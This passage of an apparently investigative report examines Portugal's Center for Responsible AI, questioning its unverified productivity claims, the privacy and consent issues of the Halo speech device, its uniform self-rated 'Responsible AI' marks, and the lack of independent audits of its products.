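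The product, Priberam Care, has three parts, which Priberam describes in *Bring the focus back to your patients*. "Assistant" supports doctors during consultations, "Notes" helps them write discharge notes, and "Codes" finds the documents they need to assign ICD-10 codes. "Codes" is well designed for explainability, because doctors can check each code against the relevant document. The main danger is that the program misses a document, since the doctor may not notice.

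A mistake in one part can also carry over to another. Coders rely on the discharge report, so if "Notes" leaves out a diagnosis and the doctor doesn't notice, the code will probably be missing too. Comparing only the report and the codes would then not reveal the mistake, because both would omit the diagnosis.

Dimas told Lusa that the product increases doctors' productivity in coding by 100%, which means they can code each record in half the time. The overall saving depends on how much of their day they spend coding. If coding takes up 10% of a doctor's day, the tool frees 5% of it, or 24 minutes in an eight-hour shift.

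He did not say who measured the gain, how many doctors and records the test included, or how many codes were wrong. The number of wrong codes matters most, because doctors can easily work faster by checking less. Suppose a doctor used to code 10 records an hour and get one wrong, and now codes 20 and gets four wrong. Productivity has risen by 100%, but the share of faulty records has doubled. A fair test would give the same records to doctors with and without the tool, time them, and have experienced coders judge the results without knowing which ones were produced with the tool.

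São João was well placed to run such a test. The hospital has also led CLIKODE, a separate project worth almost €300,000 to automate clinical coding with AI, according to CINTESIS's *CLIKODE*. The hospital could have compared Priberam's tool with both that system and unaided doctors. Without such a test, the 100% figure is a claim by the head of the consortium that paid for the product's development.

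Priberam says it built the product from scratch with all four of the Center's principles in mind. The claim is most concrete for privacy, because a clinic can host all the models itself and doesn't have to send patients' records to an outside company for processing. The clinic still has to control which of its staff can read the records.

### Halo and the question of who is speaking

Halo, the communication device for people who have lost their speech, raises harder questions about privacy. It is intended first for people with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the muscles. A headband picks up small voltages from the user's nerves and muscles, and the user hears the system through headphones. An app recognises what other people say, and a language model drafts a reply. The user can send the reply through WhatsApp or have the app speak it in a cloned voice.

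The model draws on what Farinha calls an "AI Persona", a store of the user's beliefs, preferences, relationships and conversations. When somebody asks the user a question, the program searches this store for relevant facts and gives them to the model with the question. In Farinha's example, a visitor asks whether the user needs any help, and the user replies that they would love a strawberry milkshake. If the store records that the user likes strawberry milkshakes, the model can write the whole reply from very little input.

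This could be an enormous relief to somebody who would otherwise have to spell out every word. But the model then contributes much of what the user appears to say. If a user picks one of four drafts, the model still wrote all four, and the right answer may not be among them. This matters far more when a doctor asks whether a patient wants to go on a ventilator than when the question is about a milkshake. A model that relies on old conversations may also favour what the person used to think, and people with a serious illness often change their minds. The cloned voice makes any mistake harder to notice, because the words sound like the user's own.

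Farinha describes Halo as faster than eye tracking, the established method in which people select letters by looking at them, but gives no speeds. Speed alone would be a poor measure, since the easiest way to make such a device faster is to let the model write more. A better test would be to ask users whether each sentence was what they had meant to say, giving them as much time and help as they need to answer. The slides contain testimony instead, including from the journalist Alex Hern, who found the prototype "a long way from perfect" but astonishing to witness.

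The persona also requires very intimate data. To set it up, users answer personal questions, and the company adds information from relatives and therapists as well as past conversations. In February 2025 it used GPT-4 to turn the answers into a simpler format. GPT-4 runs on the servers of OpenAI or its partner Microsoft, so the answers must have left Halo's own systems. Hospital records don't leave a clinic's systems when it runs Priberam's models on its own machines. A contract can forbid the provider to keep the data or train on it. Farinha's slides don't mention consent or how long the data is kept, but they are teaching material, and a company would normally set out its privacy terms elsewhere.

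Even if the user consents, a friend who confided in them years ago has not agreed to become part of a database. Relatives who supply information also influence how the persona speaks, and the user may not be able to correct them easily. Sword's service raises a simpler consent problem. The prescribing doctor records whether the patient agrees to share results, but that one answer cannot cover everything a company might later do with months of movement data.

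Halo seems to have survived Unbabel's sale as a separate business. Farinha was already calling it an Unbabel spin-off in February 2025, and Dimas was appearing as its founder the year after the sale. ELLIS Unit Lisbon, a local group of AI researchers, lists Halo and Unbabel separately among the companies it works with, on an undated page. These sources don't show who owns Halo, how many patients use it or what happened to the data it collected while part of Unbabel. The business plan in Farinha's slides was to charge a subscription of €100 a month and expand to people with Parkinson's disease and eventually to healthy users. People who speak through the device could lose both their voice and control over a detailed record of their lives if Halo's owner or strategy changed.

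## Has anyone outside the Center checked that the products are responsible?

The Center has rated its own products. In slides from March 2026, Dimas marks 14 of them green, yellow or red on five criteria. All 14 are green on "Responsible AI", but they do noticeably worse on value and viability.

| Criterion | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible AI | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Value | 11 | 2 | 1 |
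| Viability | 6 | 7 | 1 |

The slides don't define the criteria, explain where green ends and yellow begins, or name the people who gave the marks.

The raters, whoever they were, marked more than half the products below green on viability, so the perfect row for responsibility isn't a sign of general leniency. But because every product got the same mark for responsibility, that row can't help a hospital choose the safest product or show a team what to fix.

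On a charitable reading, the Center admitted only responsible products. If so, we should expect a uniform green row, just as a chart of a hospital's surgeons would show that all of them have medical degrees. That chart would be true and even important, because the hospital turns away people without degrees.

That reading would be easier to accept if the Center had published an example of a product it rejected or changed for this reason. Many of the products were still only plans when the consortium formed in 2022, so an entry condition could apply only to those plans. Somebody would have had to check again once there was a working system and people were using it.

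It is also possible that a green mark meant only that a product used responsible AI technologies, whatever its effects on users. Henriques and colleagues describe all 18 product pods as developing products "powered by Responsible AI technologies".

A single mark also has to cover several principles. Priberam lets clinics run its models on their own machines, while Halo's team sent users' personal answers to GPT-4. If both products are among the 14, they received the same mark despite differing considerably on privacy.

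Fairness alone is hard to reduce to one colour. INESC TEC's *How can we measure the fairness of an AI system?* explains that a single number can summarise accuracy, but fairness has several definitions that are often incompatible. Suppose two groups have the same number of honest customers, and a fraud filter wrongly flags 200 of them in each group. It also correctly flags 100 fraudsters in the first group and 300 in the second. Honest customers are equally likely to be flagged in both groups, so the filter is fair by one definition. But two-thirds of the people it flags in the first group are honest, compared with 40% in the second, so it is unfair by another. A reader can't interpret a green mark without knowing which definition the raters used.

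### Targets and results

The Center's other results are easier to check against what it promised. The targets in the table come from INESC-ID, except the patent target, which Dimas gave in Lusa's *AI consortium has 18 products, expects to bill €39M in 2027* (2026). Dimas gave Lusa the results in July 2026, except the number of jobs, which Henriques and colleagues reported two years earlier.

| Measure | Target | Reported |
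|---|---|---|
| AI products | 21 | About 18, plus Green Score |
| Patents | 20 | 25 |
| Doctorates | About 50 | 45 |
| Master's degrees | About 80 | 94 |
| Highly qualified jobs | About 215 | 163 by mid-2024 |
| Exports | More than €217 million | €39 million in turnover expected for 2027 (a different measure) |

This is a respectable record. The Center fell slightly short on doctorates but produced more graduates overall than it had planned. It came fairly close to its product target, although the original plan was to "create or leverage" products, so some may have existed before the project. Dimas's ratings cover four fewer products than he reported to Lusa, and neither source explains the difference.

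Dimas said the plan was to file 20 patents and that 25 "were created", with Sword Health as the main source. The 25 could be applications or granted patents. In either case, patent examiners check whether an invention is new and don't assess whether it treats people fairly.

The last row compares the consortium's original target for exports up to 2030 with Dimas's forecast of a single year's turnover, which includes sales within Portugal. If turnover stayed at €39 million a year from 2027 to 2030 and all of it came from abroad, exports over those four years would total €156 million, which is below the target. Faster growth could close the gap, and any earlier exports would count toward the target, but the forecast doesn't show that the Center is on course to meet it.

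None of the figures in the table measures fairness, explainability, privacy or sustainability. Green Score comes closest, since the Center intends it to measure one of the principles.

### Green Score

Green Score, the Center's energy-efficiency tool, is probably the "energy certification" solution listed in the project's official objectives, although INESC-ID doesn't use the name Green Score. Dimas didn't tell Lusa how the score works or which models it had rated, and no published method or results are easy to find.

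Without a method, even a good score would be hard to interpret. It could cover the energy used in training, in everyday use or in both, and the result depends on the hardware and the task. Energy use also has to be weighed against accuracy. Suppose one model uses 1 watt-hour to code a hospital record and gets 95% of records right, while another uses 0.6 watt-hours and gets half of them right. The second uses 40% less energy per record but more per correct record (1.2 watt-hours, compared with 1.05), and somebody still has to find and fix its mistakes.

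Other organisations have published more about how they approach such checks. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, compares models' energy use on specific tasks within a uniform framework and posts the ratings on a public leaderboard, according to its *Announcing AI Energy Score Ratings*. A developer who doubts a rating can at least compare it with other models' ratings on the same task.

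Spain has chosen a national specification, UNE 0086. According to *Spain creates a pioneering UNE specification that will measure the sustainability* (Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation, 2025), 35 experts developed it, and it covers energy, carbon emissions and water use. It also measures the system's performance, which should expose a model that saves power by performing poorly.

Green Score may be as good as either of these. But a certificate is useful mainly because someone who doesn't trust the seller can rely on it, so outsiders need to know how the Center calculates the score. If the Center published the method along with ratings for its 18 products, it would have measurements for at least one principle.

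### BridgeAI and the case studies

BridgeAI, a project that began in 2024 to help Portuguese authorities apply the EU AI Act, came closest to an outside look at the products. Moniz, Lamego and colleagues (2024) described the plan in *The BridgeAI Project*. One group would write case studies of products from the Center. Five other groups would use the case studies to consider risk assessment, ethics, training, lessons from outside the EU, and audits and other ways of enforcing the Act. After six months of preparation, the groups would meet for a three-day workshop in Lisbon and then write a paper advising the government.

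This was a sensible design, because officials who have to apply a long and abstract law can learn a lot from working through a real physiotherapy or translation system. The team prepared case studies with three of the Center's start-ups, Unbabel, Sword Health and Youverse, according to AESE's *Portugal como um player relevante na aplicação do EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), a Lisbon business school's account of a talk by project members. Working with the companies presumably gave the researchers details they couldn't have got from a website, but it also gave the companies some control over what the researchers saw.

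BridgeAI's published conclusions are about national policy. In October 2024 the project recommended a national survey of AI literacy, incentives to keep experts in Portugal and changes to the zones where companies can test new technology (Lusa, *Project recommends national survey of AI literacy*, 2024). The next month its members added a governance model for the public administration, training for civil servants and a network of experts. These recommendations don't show whether Sword's software wrongly corrected older patients more often than younger ones, or whether Unbabel's translations referred to female doctors as men.

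The risk assessment tool was the part of BridgeAI most likely to produce findings about the products. In 2024 the group's task was to determine what such a tool should contain, and by June 2025 it was to develop one. At that point the project was still recommending that Portugal create and adapt such tools. Neither of BridgeAI's two short papers reports that anyone had finished the tool or used it to score a product.

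BridgeAI recommended setting up "red teams", specialists who protect users by testing products and assessing their risks. A red team might test Sword's software on the movements of someone with a tremor, or give Priberam's coding tool a discharge report that mentions a diagnosis only in the last line. The Center's project had another 20 months to run at the time, and several of the people behind the recommendation worked on both projects. If the Center then had its own products tested this way, publishing the results would have supported the green marks far better than the slides do.

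BridgeAI was not very independent of the Center either. All nine people who wrote the 2024 paper worked at consortium members, seven of them, including Dimas, at Unbabel. Helena Moniz, who coordinated the project, sat on the Center's ethics council, and one of the three other coordinators, Nuno André, managed the Center. The Champalimaud Foundation's *Bridge AI* (2024) calls the project "an offshoot of the Center for Responsible AI". *The BridgeAI Project* (Moniz, Novais and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that part of the project's money came from the recovery programme that paid for the Center.

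The Champalimaud Foundation had its own interest in BridgeAI. Joana Lamego, who represented the foundation in the project, said its plans for a centre for AI-powered digital therapeutics were "a major motivation" for starting it. She also said companies were already working towards compliance with the Act. That may have been true, but the project had assumed it from the start and had not tested it.

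At the launch, before the groups had analysed the case studies, Moniz called them "excellent examples" of AI's potential to improve well-being, according to Notícias ao Minuto's *Portuguese project aims to train for AI literacy*. In the same statement, she said they raised ethical and legal challenges, particularly in health, and needed careful study to make sure the benefits outweighed the risks. BridgeAI was a policy project and was never meant to be an audit, so Moniz did not have to avoid praising the products in advance, as an auditor should.

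The partners also included outsiders, such as the telecommunications regulator Anacom, the British Embassy and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. Some of the international experts had closer ties to the Center. Virginia Dignum was on its ethics council, and the neurologist John Krakauer was a visiting scientist at the Champalimaud Foundation. The outsiders could have improved the policy advice, but the project's papers don't describe them testing any product.

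### What public bodies check

The government's spending portal, Mais Transparência, publishes detailed information about the money. Its page *SWORD HEALTH, S.A*, for instance, shows that by August 2026 the company had received €19,074,030, or 95.8% of what it was due, across four recovery projects, including the Center. The portal doesn't cover what the software did for patients.

The project's page on the Mais Transparência portal shows a "final evaluation score" of 0.0. According to the portal, officials give these scores when they judge applications for funding, and not every project receives one, so the 0.0 is not a verdict on the Center.

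Readers can use the portal to roughly check one of the project's official objectives, cohesion between regions. Of the €51.49 million grant, €27.76 million went to Lisbon and €12.08 million to Porto, so the two largest cities received 77% of the money. But most of the research centres and start-ups are probably based there, and a product made in Porto can help patients in a remote village. Anyone can look up the grant figures and argue about them, but nobody can do that with the Center's marks for responsibility.

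Dimas's figure for "execution" also concerns money. He told Lusa that the consortium had reached 87% by the end of March 2026, with €66 million invested, more than €20 million of it private. This shows that the members were carrying out their spending plans and that the companies had invested substantial sums of their own, but not whether any team had counted its errors by age or sex.

IAPMEI, whose approval the Center needed to change its lead company, is more concerned with delivery. A national commission also monitors the recovery plan's progress, and Portuguese and European courts of auditors examine how public bodies manage such funds. These institutions could establish whether the Center spent its grant properly and built what it promised. Checking whether a translation system is biased would require different expertise and access to the system itself.

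Neither the spending portal nor BridgeAI's papers mention an independent audit of the whole portfolio. Unpublished checks may still exist, since a company can keep an audit private and a hospital may test a product before buying it. Peer reviewers have examined some of the consortium's research, but they assessed the methods described in papers, not the products customers use.

The AI Act could eventually require checks that come much closer to testing for responsible behaviour. Its requirements for "high-risk" systems include examining data for bias, giving users enough information to interpret the output and letting humans oversee the system. Before selling such a system, a company has to complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets these requirements.

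Abreu Advogados' *Comissão Europeia publica orientações sobre sistemas de IA de alto risco* (2026) explains that a system can count as high-risk in two ways. It can be a product, or a safety component of one, that EU product law already requires a third party to assess. Sword's software would qualify if it is a medical device that needs such an assessment. A system can also be high-risk because it is used in one of the areas listed in the Act. Ordinary translation is not on the list, and the Act exempts fraud detection from its entry on credit scoring. Some of the Center's products may therefore never need an assessment.

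The teams also had little settled guidance to work from. The European Commission published draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems on 19 May 2026 and accepted comments until 23 June, a week before the Center's funded project ended.

Even a completed assessment wouldn't always be an outside check, because the AI Act lets developers assess most systems in the listed areas themselves. The Portuguese government's *AI Act* page suggests that an external inspector is required, since it describes certification as mandatory for high-risk systems. Public authorities can still investigate later. In Portugal, 14 bodies coordinated by Anacom are to check that companies follow the Act, according to remarks published by SRS Legal, in which the lawyer Luís Neto Galvão warned that Portuguese regulators often coordinate poorly.

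The Center could have sought voluntary certification without waiting for the law. The engineering association IEEE runs one such scheme, CertifAIEd, in which trained assessors examine the ethics of an AI system. Lexology's *Panoramic Next Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a lawyer at VdA, the consortium's law firm, as the only certified lead assessor in Portugal. She was responsible for one of VdA's contributions to the Center and took part in BridgeAI. The consortium therefore had this expertise among its members, but it would probably have had to find a lead assessor abroad for an independent assessment under the scheme.
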